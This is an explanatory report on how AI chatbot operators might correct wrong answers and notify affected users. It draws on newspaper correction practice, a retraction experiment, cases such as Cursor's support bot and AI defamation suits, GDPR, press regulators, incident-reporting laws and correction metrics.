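Silverman calls this last practice "scrubbing" and thinks no responsible journalist should do it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It was common when the Review surveyed magazines about their websites in 2010. iMediaEthics' *CJR Study* reports that 45 percent corrected factual errors without telling readers, 37 percent corrected them and added a note, and 1 percent listed all errors in a special section. The Review's *Tangled Web* reports that 54 percent made silent corrections where a web editor decided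 what to publish. Only 665 of about 3,000 magazines answered, and they described their own conduct, so the real rates of silent correction could be higher.

Chris Rovzar of New York Magazine questioned whether acknowledging mundane spelling errors serves readers when an editor can just fix them. It probably doesn't. But someone may have acted on a wrong job title, and if an editor corrects it silently, a reader who remembers "director" and now finds "deputy director" can't tell whether the story or their memory has changed.

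When an operator repairs an AI system, users are not told that an earlier answer was wrong unless the operator adds a notice. The chatbot writes each answer afresh, so the corrected answer about Whitlock doesn't mention the old one.

### What a retraction does to belief and trust

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues tested how people respond when a news outlet admits that it got a story wrong. They recruited 2,862 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed each of them an imitation Twitter feed with five tweets. One tweet, under the name of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State.

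The story was based on a real one that the CBC and The New York Times had both retracted. The researchers used the CBC's name because Americans have weaker opinions about it.

Participants rated how accurate they thought the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC. They then saw a second feed, chosen at random, that contained a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from someone else questioning the story, both in either order, or neither. Afterwards, they answered the questions again. The table shows the effects on four-point scales, compared with people who saw neither message.

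| Message in the second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, outsider first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among people who saw neither message, 63 percent still thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the outsider's doubts and 19 percent of those who saw the CBC's retraction.

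The retraction improved accuracy much more than it reduced trust. The effects, each divided by the spread of people's answers, were 0.91 for accuracy and 0.12 for trust. Trust fell most among people who initially trusted the news media most.

Adding the outsider's doubts to the retraction made it less effective, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest the extra message may have diluted the retraction or confused people. An operator that wants users to drop a false belief should therefore give them a clear notice without adding other people's speculation.

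The study covered one story from an outlet that most participants didn't know well, and the researchers measured trust only minutes later. The CBC was also withdrawing a whole story. People might lose less trust after a notice about one wrong job title, though they might lose more if a chatbot sent such notices every week.

### The incentive to keep quiet

Users get most of the benefit of a correction, while the operator bears the loss of trust. An operator that cares only about its reputation may therefore prefer to say nothing.

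In *The Corrections Dilemma*, a News Co/Lab article about the experiment, Nyhan replies that an outlet is "going to take the hit anyway" if somebody else reveals the error. The experiment only partly supports this. The outsider's doubts alone lowered trust in the CBC by 0.06 points, and the CBC's own retraction lowered it by 0.11, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Suppose an outlet hides an error and loses nothing if nobody finds out. If a critic exposes the error and the outlet has to retract, it loses 0.14 points (last row of the table). On average, the outlet loses less trust by hiding the error than by correcting it, unless the chance of exposure is above about 79 percent (0.11 divided by 0.14). A chatbot's wrong answers are private, so the chance that anyone exposes a particular one is usually far lower.

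An exposed cover-up could damage trust much more than an ordinary mistake, but the experiment didn't test this, because the outsider only questioned the story and never accused the CBC of knowingly hiding an error. If being caught hiding an error lost five times as much trust as promptly retracting it, hiding would lose more trust on average once the chance of exposure passed 20 percent. The chance that some error is exposed also grows with the number hidden. If an operator hides 200 errors and each independently has a 1 percent chance of coming out, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will, and journalists would then want to know about the others.

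An operator that keeps quiet about errors can still lose credibility with people who notice them. In the newspaper audits, sources who saw more errors gave the paper lower credibility ratings.

Some loss of trust in a chatbot may even be useful. Many people who don't check AI answers say it is because they trust the AI. If a notice leads the resident to check the next answer about a deadline, the operator has lost a little trust it hadn't earned. But this gives a company with competitors little reason to send notices, so unless a law requires them, it helps to set the rules for sending them before anyone knows which errors the rules will apply to.

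### Reaching the people who saw the mistake

The participants in the experiment saw the retraction because the researchers showed it to them. Outside a laboratory, few people see the correction to something they have read.

Andrew Guess, Nyhan and Jason Reifler recorded the web browsing of 2,525 Americans, with their permission, around the 2016 election. They identified 111 people who had visited an untrustworthy site and read an article there that a fact-checker had found false. Only 3 of the 111 also read the fact-check. Poynter (2018) points out that others may have learned the truth from different news outlets. The fact-checks were on separate websites, so a note attached to the original article might have reached more people.

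Some newsrooms have tried sending corrections directly to readers. In 2019, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram withdrew a column criticizing a Texas politician because it relied on incorrect government records. Staff from a sister paper and News Co/Lab, a journalism project at Arizona State University, looked up who had shared the column on social media and sent several of them the correction. One person deleted the post, one refused to help and the others didn't reply, according to News Co/Lab's *Helping corrections catch up to mistakes in a social media world*. Doing this by hand was too slow for a busy newsroom.

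The project then built Correx, software that finds people who have shared a story on Twitter and helps editors reply to them. News Co/Lab's *Introducing the Correx tool* (2020) describes grateful replies to The Kansas City Star and to El País in Uruguay, but does not report how many people saw a correction or shared it. The Star's example was an update to a story about coronavirus cases, and an update is easier to send than an admission of error.

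Facebook could do this on a much larger scale because it knew which posts each user had liked or commented on. In April 2020, it announced messages for people who had interacted with harmful falsehoods about COVID-19 that it had since removed. The messages directed them to a list of myths debunked by the World Health Organization. Critics found the messages vague, according to Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation*.

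That December, Facebook replaced them with specific notifications. Rosen (2020), a Facebook executive, explains in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that a user who clicked on one saw a picture of the post, how they had interacted with it, and why it was false. Rosen doesn't report whether the new version changed anyone's mind. People who had read a false post without reacting to it got no message, although they may have believed it just as firmly.

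Facebook also changed its rulings on the origin of COVID-19. In February 2021 it began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped. An operator that sends notices about a question experts haven't settled may later have to correct those notices.

Other companies keep track of who has the faulty material. Amazon knows who bought an e-book. According to Amazon KDP's *Book Update Customer Notifications*, it sends the author's changes to earlier buyers after they close the book, unless they have turned updates off. This fixes the reader's copy, but the reader may still believe the error. Indies Unlimited's *How to Notify Amazon Buyers about New Content in Your eBook* (2016) describes Amazon's policy at the time, which was to email buyers about major corrections.

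Zotero, a program researchers use to store and cite papers, comes closer to what an AI operator needs. If a journal retracts a paper already in a user's library, Zotero flags it and warns the user again when they try to cite it, according to Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration*. The second warning is the more useful one because it comes when the user is about to rely on the paper.

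### What AI operators have done so far

No AI operator appears to have written to everyone who received a particular wrong answer. The closest cases are public statements, general warnings and a feature for questions that an assistant couldn't answer.

In 2025, a customer of Cursor, an AI programming tool, asked why it kept logging people out when they switched devices. The company's support bot replied by email that this was expected under a new policy. Fortune reported that no such policy existed. The company corrected the claim in a Reddit post three hours later, after some customers had cancelled, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. A public post made sense because the story was already spreading on Reddit. But the bot had answered by email, so the company should also have been able to email anyone who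 had received the false reply.

When ChatGPT began to produce gibberish, OpenAI acknowledged the fault on its public status page, as 404 Media reported. A status page suits a fault that users can see for themselves, but the resident with the flooded basement would have no reason to check one.

The Washington Post relied on a general warning when it launched AI-generated podcasts in December 2025. The software chose stories to suit each listener and wrote the scripts. Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff found invented and misattributed quotes, and that the Post's standards editor called the errors "frustrating". Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* reported that between 68 and 84 percent of scripts had failed in three rounds of testing, though the Post had told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt.

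A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the original stories. Chappell reported in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create* (2025) that the staff union pointed out that the Post corrects errors in its articles and asked why the paper would support technology held to a lower standard. A general warning can make people more careful, but listeners who heard a false quote still don't know which one it was.

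In 2018 Amazon introduced an optional feature that told users when Alexa, its voice assistant, had found the answer to a question it couldn't answer earlier (Engadget, 2018). The feature covered only simple facts, and Amazon was giving users good news. Telling users that an earlier answer was wrong uses much the same technology but is more embarrassing.

### Four choices for an operator

An operator can put a message in the conversation, directly below the wrong answer. This shows exactly what was wrong, and only to the user who got the answer. But many users never reopen an old conversation, so they would miss the message, just as readers miss a note under an online story they don't revisit. The chatbot could also mention the error the next time the user asks about the same subject, much as Zotero warns people who are about to cite a retracted paper.

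An email or phone notification has a better chance of reaching the user in time, but it also raises more privacy problems. A message on a locked screen about "your question on HIV medicine" could reveal a secret to a partner or colleague. The message should say only that an earlier answer contained an error, and the user should have to sign in to see the details.

A public list of known errors can help people who have no account or have deleted their conversations. It also lets outsiders see which errors the operator has admitted. But few users will read the list, and an entry that repeats a false accusation, such as the one about Ashley MacIsaac, could spread the accusation further. The operator can list such an error without repeating the claim or naming the person.

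The remaining choice is to fix the error and do nothing else. This is sensible for many small errors, because every notice takes up some of the user's attention. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day and 6 percent of the answers contain an error. Correcting every error would mean sending that person about 18 notices a month, and they would soon stop reading them. If only one error in 50 were serious enough for a notice, the person would get one about every three months.

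It can be hard to notify only the people who got a wrong answer. Suppose 20,000 stored conversations mention the water department and 200 of them contain the wrong title. Software that catches 95 percent of the wrong answers, but also flags 1 percent of the correct ones, would pick out 190 people who were misled and 198 who weren't. More than half of the notices would go to people who had received a correct answer. A second check of the flagged conversations would remove most of these mistakes, but more software or staff would have to read them.

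Searching the conversations on the user's own device would be more private. Zotero team member dstillman addressed a similar problem in *Available for beta testing*, writing that it was important for retraction alerts to work for people who don't upload their libraries. An AI operator could send its list of known errors to each user's app, which would check the stored conversations for matches and show the notice without reporting them to the operator. This works only if the conversations are stored on the device. In any case, an operator shouldn't keep conversations for years just to correct them.

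Even a correctly addressed notice may go to someone who never relied on the answer. The operator usually can't tell whether the resident sent the claim to Whitlock or phoned the city first. Asking everyone would be intrusive, so the operator has to decide whether to send a notice based on the error and what the conversation shows about the user's plans.

### When to send a notice

A reasonable rule for telling people about an error depends on how much harm the error could do and whether they can still do something about it. The table uses the same three severity levels as the operator's audits.

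| Severity | The person can still act | It is too late to act |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Notify the account at once | Notify the account |
| Misleading | Notify the account | Add a message to the conversation |
| Minor | Repair only, or add to the public list | Repair only |

The operator should tell people who were misled by a severe error even when it seems too late to help them, because it may not be. They may also need to know what happened to them in order to get treatment or compensation. If the operator can't identify everyone affected, it should also publish a notice.

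Suppose a chatbot told 400 people to take a medicine four times a day when the safe limit was twice. Once a qualified reviewer has confirmed the error, the operator should notify them within hours, without waiting for the repair. If one person in 20 followed the advice, the notice would warn 20 people in danger, which justifies sending the other 380 a message they didn't need.

The wording matters, because a frightened user might stop taking a medicine they need. The notice should give the correct limit, tell people who have exceeded it to get medical advice immediately, and warn the others not to stop treatment without asking a doctor or pharmacist. The operator should still write to users two months later. Most will have finished the packet by then, but some may have kept the leftover pills or passed the advice on to a relative.

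If an AI system tells 400 people that a film came out in 1994 instead of 1995, almost none of them will act on the error, so fixing the system is enough. But if one of them is writing a film festival programme, the error is misleading for that person, and a notice is worth sending until the programme goes to print. If the system instead gave the wrong date for a screening next Thursday, the operator should send a correction before Thursday to everyone who asked about it, because a later one won't help them attend.

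How well the rule works depends on how accurately the operator guesses what each user was going to do. When a conversation gives no clue, the operator can assume the most common use of such an answer, or the most dangerous plausible use if the error could injure someone.

In Whitlock's case, the engineer found 40 stored answers that called her the director. Suppose that six of them also told the user to send her a damage claim, and that the city accepts claims for 90 days after a flood. Those six people can still file a claim, so the operator sends a notice to their accounts. The other 34 seem to have been only curious, so for them the error was minor and the repair is enough.

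After signing in, the resident reads: "On March 3, we told you to send your damage claim to Dana Whitlock, the director of the water department. This was wrong. Whitlock is the deputy director, and the city's claims office handles damage claims. Our system used a faulty press release, which we have removed. If you have already sent your claim, please contact the claims office before the deadline."

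The resident sends the claim again with three weeks to spare. The operator can't reach one of the other five, who has deleted their account, but it can still warn Whitlock's department, without naming anyone, that some damage claims may have gone to her by mistake.

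## Outside bodies and laws that can require a correction

So far, the operator has corrected errors only because it chose to. If it had rejected the clerk's report, or repaired the system without writing to the resident, neither the clerk nor the resident would have had an obvious place to appeal. Newspaper readers can take a complaint that the paper has refused to several other places, though each handles only some kinds of error.

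### Ombudsmen and press councils

An ombudsman hears readers' complaints and criticizes the newspaper in public. Ombudsmen work for the paper but outside the newsroom's chain of command, and anyone can write to them for free. The Guardian's readers' editor can publish corrections, but many ombudsmen can only investigate and recommend, and few have to meet a deadline. At The Washington Post, ombudsman Andrew Alexander exposed hundreds of neglected correction requests but couldn't stop the delays from returning.

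Reporters may tell an ombudsman things they wouldn't tell an editor. According to Brookings' *Corrections* (1998), reporters told Geneva Overholser, an ombudsman at the Washington Post in the 1990s, that they had learned not to mention an error if nobody complained, because editors didn't want their own bosses to know about it.

A press council is a separate body that judges newspapers against a code of conduct. Most British newspaper publishers belong to and fund one called the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Anyone can complain to it about a significant inaccuracy, normally within four months of publication. The newspaper usually gets up to 28 days to settle the complaint before IPSO investigates, and a disputed case can take months more.

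IPSO can order a newspaper to print a correction and decide where it appears. It can't order an apology, and it has never fined a publisher, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026). The panel assesses whether press regulators meet official standards.

The table shows what happened to the complaints and enquiries IPSO received in 2025. The figures come from the *IPSO Annual Report* and Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025*.

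| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or outside IPSO's remit | 5,729 | 87.7% |
| Still open | 140 | 2.1% |
| Handled with advice or in other ways | 110 | 1.7% |
| Investigated and upheld | 53 | 0.8% |
| Investigated and resolved with the complainant | 193 | 3.0% |
| Investigated and not upheld | 62 | 0.9% |
| Investigated, but another person's complaint took the lead | 191 | 2.9% |
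| Investigated, but the complainant dropped it | 56 | 0.9% |
| Total | 6,534 | 100% |

These figures don't include a count of corrections. If every upheld or resolved complaint had produced one, the total would be 246, or just under 4 percent of all complaints. The real number is probably lower. One upheld complaint, for example, was about The Sun's intrusion into a family's grief, which a correction can't fix.

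IPSO and its critics describe the same year very differently. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, point out that IPSO upheld only about 1 percent of complaints. They write for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation. IPSO reports that 68 percent ended well for the public. It seems to have divided the 246 upheld or resolved complaints by 364, which is the number it investigated minus the 191 for which someone else was the lead complainant. Neither percentage shows how many rejected complaints were valid, and Sparkes and Chivers say that IPSO doesn't publish its reasons for dismissing 3,785 of them at the first stage.

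### Libel law and the discount for retracting

A person or company can sue a newspaper for libel over a false statement that damages their reputation. A court can award damages and, in some countries, forbid the newspaper to repeat the statement. Suits are expensive and often take years. They are also useless against most of the errors found in the newspaper audits, such as calling a deputy director the director, because those errors harm nobody's reputation.

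Some US states give newspapers a financial reason to correct a libel quickly. Under California Civil Code section 48a, a person who says they were libeled must send the publisher a written demand for a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement. The publisher then has three weeks to print a correction about as prominently as the original. If it does, it owes only "special damages", which are financial losses that the person can prove, according to the state's standard jury instructions (CACI). Otherwise, the person can also seek money for the harm to their reputation and, if the publisher acted with malice, damages meant as punishment.

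Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a restaurant owner has a fraud conviction. The owner loses $8,000 in cancelled bookings, and a jury would put the damage to the owner's reputation at $100,000. Under the California law, a prompt correction reduces what the newspaper could owe from $108,000 to $8,000. In the retraction experiment, an outlet that cared only about trust did better on average by hiding an error that was unlikely to come out. The California law can make correcting the error the better choice, but only for libels and only if the injured person asks for a correction.

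The California Legislature (2015) extended the rule to weekly and online news publications. A chatbot probably doesn't count as either, so its operator can't rely on the same reduction in damages.

### The European right to correct personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has the closest thing to a newspaper correction for AI answers. It lets people require an organization to correct inaccurate personal data about them, without having to show that the error harmed them. The organization has one month to respond, or three in complicated cases. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order a correction and impose a fine.

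In April 2024, the privacy group noyb tested this right with an ordinary error, a wrong birth date that ChatGPT had given for an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune that he was that figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI could filter or block data in answers to requests that used his name, but only by filtering out everything about him.

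That would have removed an accurate account of Schrems's work along with the wrong date. An operator whose chatbot searches the web can now supply a page with the right date instead. The complaint also objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed where the false date came from.

In 2025, noyb brought a second complaint, about a much worse error. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, which made the rest easier to believe. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI has since updated the model, but noyb maintained that the company had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule.

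Neither complaint appears to have led to an order against OpenAI so far. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

The right belongs only to the living person whom the data describes. A company can't use it, and neither can a user who receives a wrong answer about someone else. The GDPR requires an organization that corrects data to notify everyone it gave the wrong version to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An authority could conceivably apply that rule to a chatbot's users, which would make correction notices compulsory for some errors.

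### Libel suits over AI answers

The first major US ruling favoured the operator. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI that June and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the Georgia court's three grounds:

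1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen several warnings and concluded that the accusation was false.
2. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it had met the higher standard of fault that applies to public figures.
3. Walters had suffered no loss that he could recover.

ABA Journal and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) both report that Walters couldn't obtain punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Anyone in a similar position therefore has reason to complain to the operator in writing before suing.

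Later plaintiffs have had stronger facts. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026, so the first ten months settled only which court would hear it.

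The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Starbuck then sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let that case proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge applied ordinary libel rules and left new questions about AI for later. A month earlier, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) had advised that such suits were struggling, especially where the operator used disclaimers or the plaintiff couldn't prove harm. No US court appears to have held an AI company liable for libel yet.

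A German court has gone further in a case about Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher got overviews that linked it to subscription traps and to companies it had nothing to do with. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search. One source for the overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publisher.

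The judgment, LG München I (2026), includes a timeline of the complaint. On February 2, the publisher's lawyers contacted Google by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which the lawyers filled in. On February 10, a similar overview was still appearing. On February 24, Google asked for more information. The court ruled on May 28, 115 days after the first letter, even though the procedure was urgent.

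The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they contained connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. It banned eight statements about the publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the order is an interim injunction.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that the overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. They added that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. But in Georgia, ChatGPT's warnings had helped OpenAI win. Adding a warning may therefore reduce an operator's legal risk in some places without making its answers more accurate.

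By the time of the ruling, Google's overviews had changed, and some told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had made no binding promise and couldn't rule out that the old statements would return. The order only forbids Google to repeat the statements. The publisher hadn't asked the court to make Google notify people who had already read them, so those people may still think the publisher is a scam.

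The law in Germany isn't settled. Google plans to appeal, and in early June a Berlin court, in a different context, treated AI Overviews as ordinary search results for which Google has only limited liability (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*). In England, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which Tedone thinks would be difficult if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it. In Canada, Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an answer that lost him a concert, so he should find it easier to show harm.

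### Duties to monitor systems and report incidents

Some newer laws apply even when no injured person has complained. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

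Both duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice the duties start later. Article 55 of the Act already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, is also in force.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
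|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
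| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If one of the 400 people in the earlier example of a wrong medicine limit had died, the death probably wouldn't be a reportable incident in California. Article 73 probably wouldn't cover it either, because a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system.

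Most of the errors that newspaper sources marked were far milder than what AI incident laws cover. If AI errors are similar, these laws will miss nearly all of them. The voluntary form that Longpre and colleagues propose would at least accept reports of flaws that haven't hurt anyone. Under the incident laws, reports go to officials, and a person who received a wrong answer has no right to a correction notice.

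### Would an independent complaints body help?

Most people misled by a chatbot have no outside body suited to their problem. The resident with the flooded basement has no damaged reputation and no wrong personal data, and a lawsuit over a misdirected claim would probably cost more than the claim. An independent complaints body could take cases like this after the operator had rejected the complaint or left it unanswered for, say, four weeks. It could order a repair, check that it worked, and require the operator to notify the people who got the wrong answer. The Munich case suggests that outside review can help, because the judges found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but hadn't, even after the complaint.

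One objection is that a complaints body would receive too many complaints. In the earlier illustration, ChatGPT gives 2.5 million wrong answers a day. If users reported 1 percent of them, and 1 percent of those reports went on to the complaints body, it would receive 250 complaints a day, or about 91,000 a year, which is 14 times what IPSO received in 2025. Complaint numbers can also jump unexpectedly. IPSO counted 38,658 complaints in 2022 and 8,045 in 2023, according to Prolific North (2025).

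Grouping complaints about the same AI error would help. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority combines complaints about the same matter into one case, and its *2025 complaints and cases in context* lists about 36,000 complaints that made up about 22,000 cases. AI complaints might be harder to group, because two people who received the same false claim may have seen it worded differently.

If the body investigated 8.5 percent of complaints, as IPSO does, and spent ten hours on each, it would need nearly 50 full-time investigators. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily pay its share of the cost, but a shop with a customer service chatbot couldn't, so a fee for each case would be fairer than a flat charge. The fee would also give operators a reason to settle valid complaints early, though it might tempt them to settle invalid ones too.

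Disputed facts are harder. The Munich court dealt with them partly by deciding who had to prove what. Google had to prove that seriously damaging statements were true, and it failed. But the publisher had to disprove a harmless claim that it worked with a certain debt collector. It hadn't, so the court refused to ban that statement. A complaints body could use the same rule. It should decline questions that experts haven't settled, such as the origin of COVID-19.

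The most serious objection is that operators would suppress true statements to avoid trouble. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will lead AI search tools to stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. In the Munich case, Google pointed to real reviews in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that anonymous reviews didn't prove such claims. After a ruling like that, an operator might find it safer to leave out all customer complaints, including justified ones.

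People can also use a complaints system to wear a publisher down. The owner of the Daily Express told Prolific North that one person had made 138 complaints about the paper's website in part of 2025, all of which IPSO rejected. But IPSO took up 19 others, apparently from the same person. Of the 12 it had finished, it had upheld three, and seven had been resolved. A ban on persistent complainers would have blocked the ten complaints that were upheld or resolved.

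These risks are manageable if the body publishes every ruling and can order a correction but not the removal of a true statement. It should also let anyone challenge an operator for blocking accurate information. With those limits, an outside body would be worth trying for misleading and severe errors. Minor errors are too numerous for it to handle one at a time, so operators would still have to find and repair most of them.

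No existing route would have helped the clerk during the six weeks when the operator didn't act on the accepted report about Whitlock's title. The wrong title wasn't libellous, Whitlock had no GDPR right against a US operator serving US users, and nobody was hurt. If there had been a complaints body, the clerk could have sent it the operator's acceptance after four weeks. The operator had already conceded the error, so the investigator could have ordered the repair and the six notices without having to decide who was right about the title.

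## Measuring how well the whole process works

The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, after it began inviting reports from readers. The count was still high in 2011, at 3,500 for the year (iMediaEthics, 2012). An operator that improves its feedback button and its handling of reports should expect a similar increase, and people will then ask whether its chatbot is getting worse.

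### What a rising count can mean

The number of corrections depends on how many stories contain errors, what share of those stories people report, and what share of the reported stories the paper corrects. The invented figures below show different ways the number could rise from about one correction a day to nine.

| What changed | Stories with errors per year | Share reported | Share of reported stories corrected | Corrections |
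|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 10% | 18% | 360 |
| More errors | 180,000 | 10% | 18% | 3,240 |
| More reports | 20,000 | 90% | 18% | 3,240 |
| More reports and more willingness to correct | 20,000 | 30% | 54% | 3,240 |

Corrections at the Times rose ninefold, and more errors can't explain most of that rise if the newspaper resembled those that researchers audited around 1980. Sources found errors in about half of those newspapers' stories, so the share of stories with errors could at most have doubled. But more errors could easily explain part of the rise. On the Media reported that the Times had created the post of corrections commissioner after its top editors acknowledged that it was making too many mistakes. Slate credited the newspaper's invitations to readers, which may also have contributed.

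Other editors have interpreted their own correction counts in opposite ways. Orloff's *The Corrections* collects several examples from 2004. The Rocky Mountain News published 498 corrections, 68 more than the year before, and its editor took this as a sign that staff were catching errors more aggressively. The San Diego Union-Tribune's count rose by only 2 percent, but its reader representative worried because so many of the mistakes were avoidable. The Akron Beacon Journal published just 388, and its public editor admitted that people might be reporting few mistakes to the paper.

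The number of error reports can also rise because more people use the product. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, 2011) compared defect reports with installations for the programs in Debian, a free collection of software. Rarely installed programs always had few reports, while popular ones could have few or many. If a chatbot's use doubles, its operator will probably get about twice as many reports even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Dividing reports by the number of answers removes that effect, but a rise in the resulting rate could still come from either more errors or a greater tendency to report them.

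Measuring how well the whole process works requires an independent audit, which counts errors whether or not anyone noticed them. Once the operator knows the number of errors, it can use its own records to calculate what share were reported and what share were corrected.

### The measures, and one week's results

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers in a week. Judges check a random sample of 4,000 and find that 200, or 5 percent, are wrong, so the chatbot gave about 500,000 wrong answers that week. Users send 5,000 reports of factual errors, each about a different answer, and reviewers confirm 3,000 of them. A month later, engineers have fixed the causes of 900 of the confirmed errors.

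One of the repaired errors was a wrong tax deadline, which the chatbot gave to 40,000 people that week. The operator sent correction notices to the 34,000 it could reach. When staff tested the repair, 3 of 300 answers still gave the wrong date.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong answers in the audit ÷ answers audited | 200 ÷ 4,000 = 5% |
| Reporting rate | Wrong answers reported ÷ estimated wrong answers | 3,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.6% |
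| Acceptance rate | Reports accepted ÷ reports decided | 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60% |
| Repaired share of confirmed reports | Confirmed reports repaired ÷ confirmed reports | 900 ÷ 3,000 = 30% |
| Correction rate | Confirmed reports repaired ÷ estimated wrong answers | 900 ÷ 500,000 = 0.18% |
| Time to repair | Days until half of all confirmed reports have a working repair | Over 30 |
| Recurrence rate (tax deadline) | Wrong answers in the repeat test ÷ answers in that test | 3 ÷ 300 = 1% |
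| Share of affected people told | People sent a notice ÷ people given a wrong answer | 34,000 ÷ 500,000 = 6.8% |

The operator can truthfully announce that it repaired 30 percent of confirmed errors, but the 900 repaired reports are 0.18 percent of the wrong answers. Many readers would take the 30 percent figure to mean that the operator dealt with nearly a third of all its errors. By comparison, the newspapers in Maier's study corrected 1.9 percent of their flawed stories.

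The reporting rate is at least 0.6 percent, because reviewers may have wrongly rejected some of the other 2,000 reports. The share of people told about their wrong answers assumes one wrong answer per person. That share also changes greatly if we count only the people who got the wrong tax deadline, because the operator told 85 percent of them.

An operator can understate its time to repair by counting only the repairs it has finished. Suppose half of the 900 repairs took six days or less. The operator could advertise a median of six days, even though 2,100 confirmed reports still have no repair. The median for all 3,000 reports is the time it takes to repair 1,500 of them, and after a month the operator is still 600 short. An average of completed corrections would also have left out The Washington Post's backlog of unresolved requests, and the report about Dana Whitlock's job title during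 the six weeks it sat at the bottom of an engineer's list.

### Counting the people each error reaches

The correction rate of 0.18 percent understates what the operator's work achieves, because it includes only answers that somebody reported. A repair also prevents wrong answers to people who would never have reported them.

Suppose the 3,000 confirmed reports belong to 120 error types, and the 900 repaired reports belong to 30 of those types. Before the repairs, the wrong tax deadline reached 40,000 people a week, and each of the other 29 repaired types reached 100. Afterwards, the wrong deadline still reaches 2,000 people a week, and the other 29 errors have stopped. The repairs prevent 38,000 + 2,900 = 40,900 wrong answers a week, or 8.2 percent of the 500,000.

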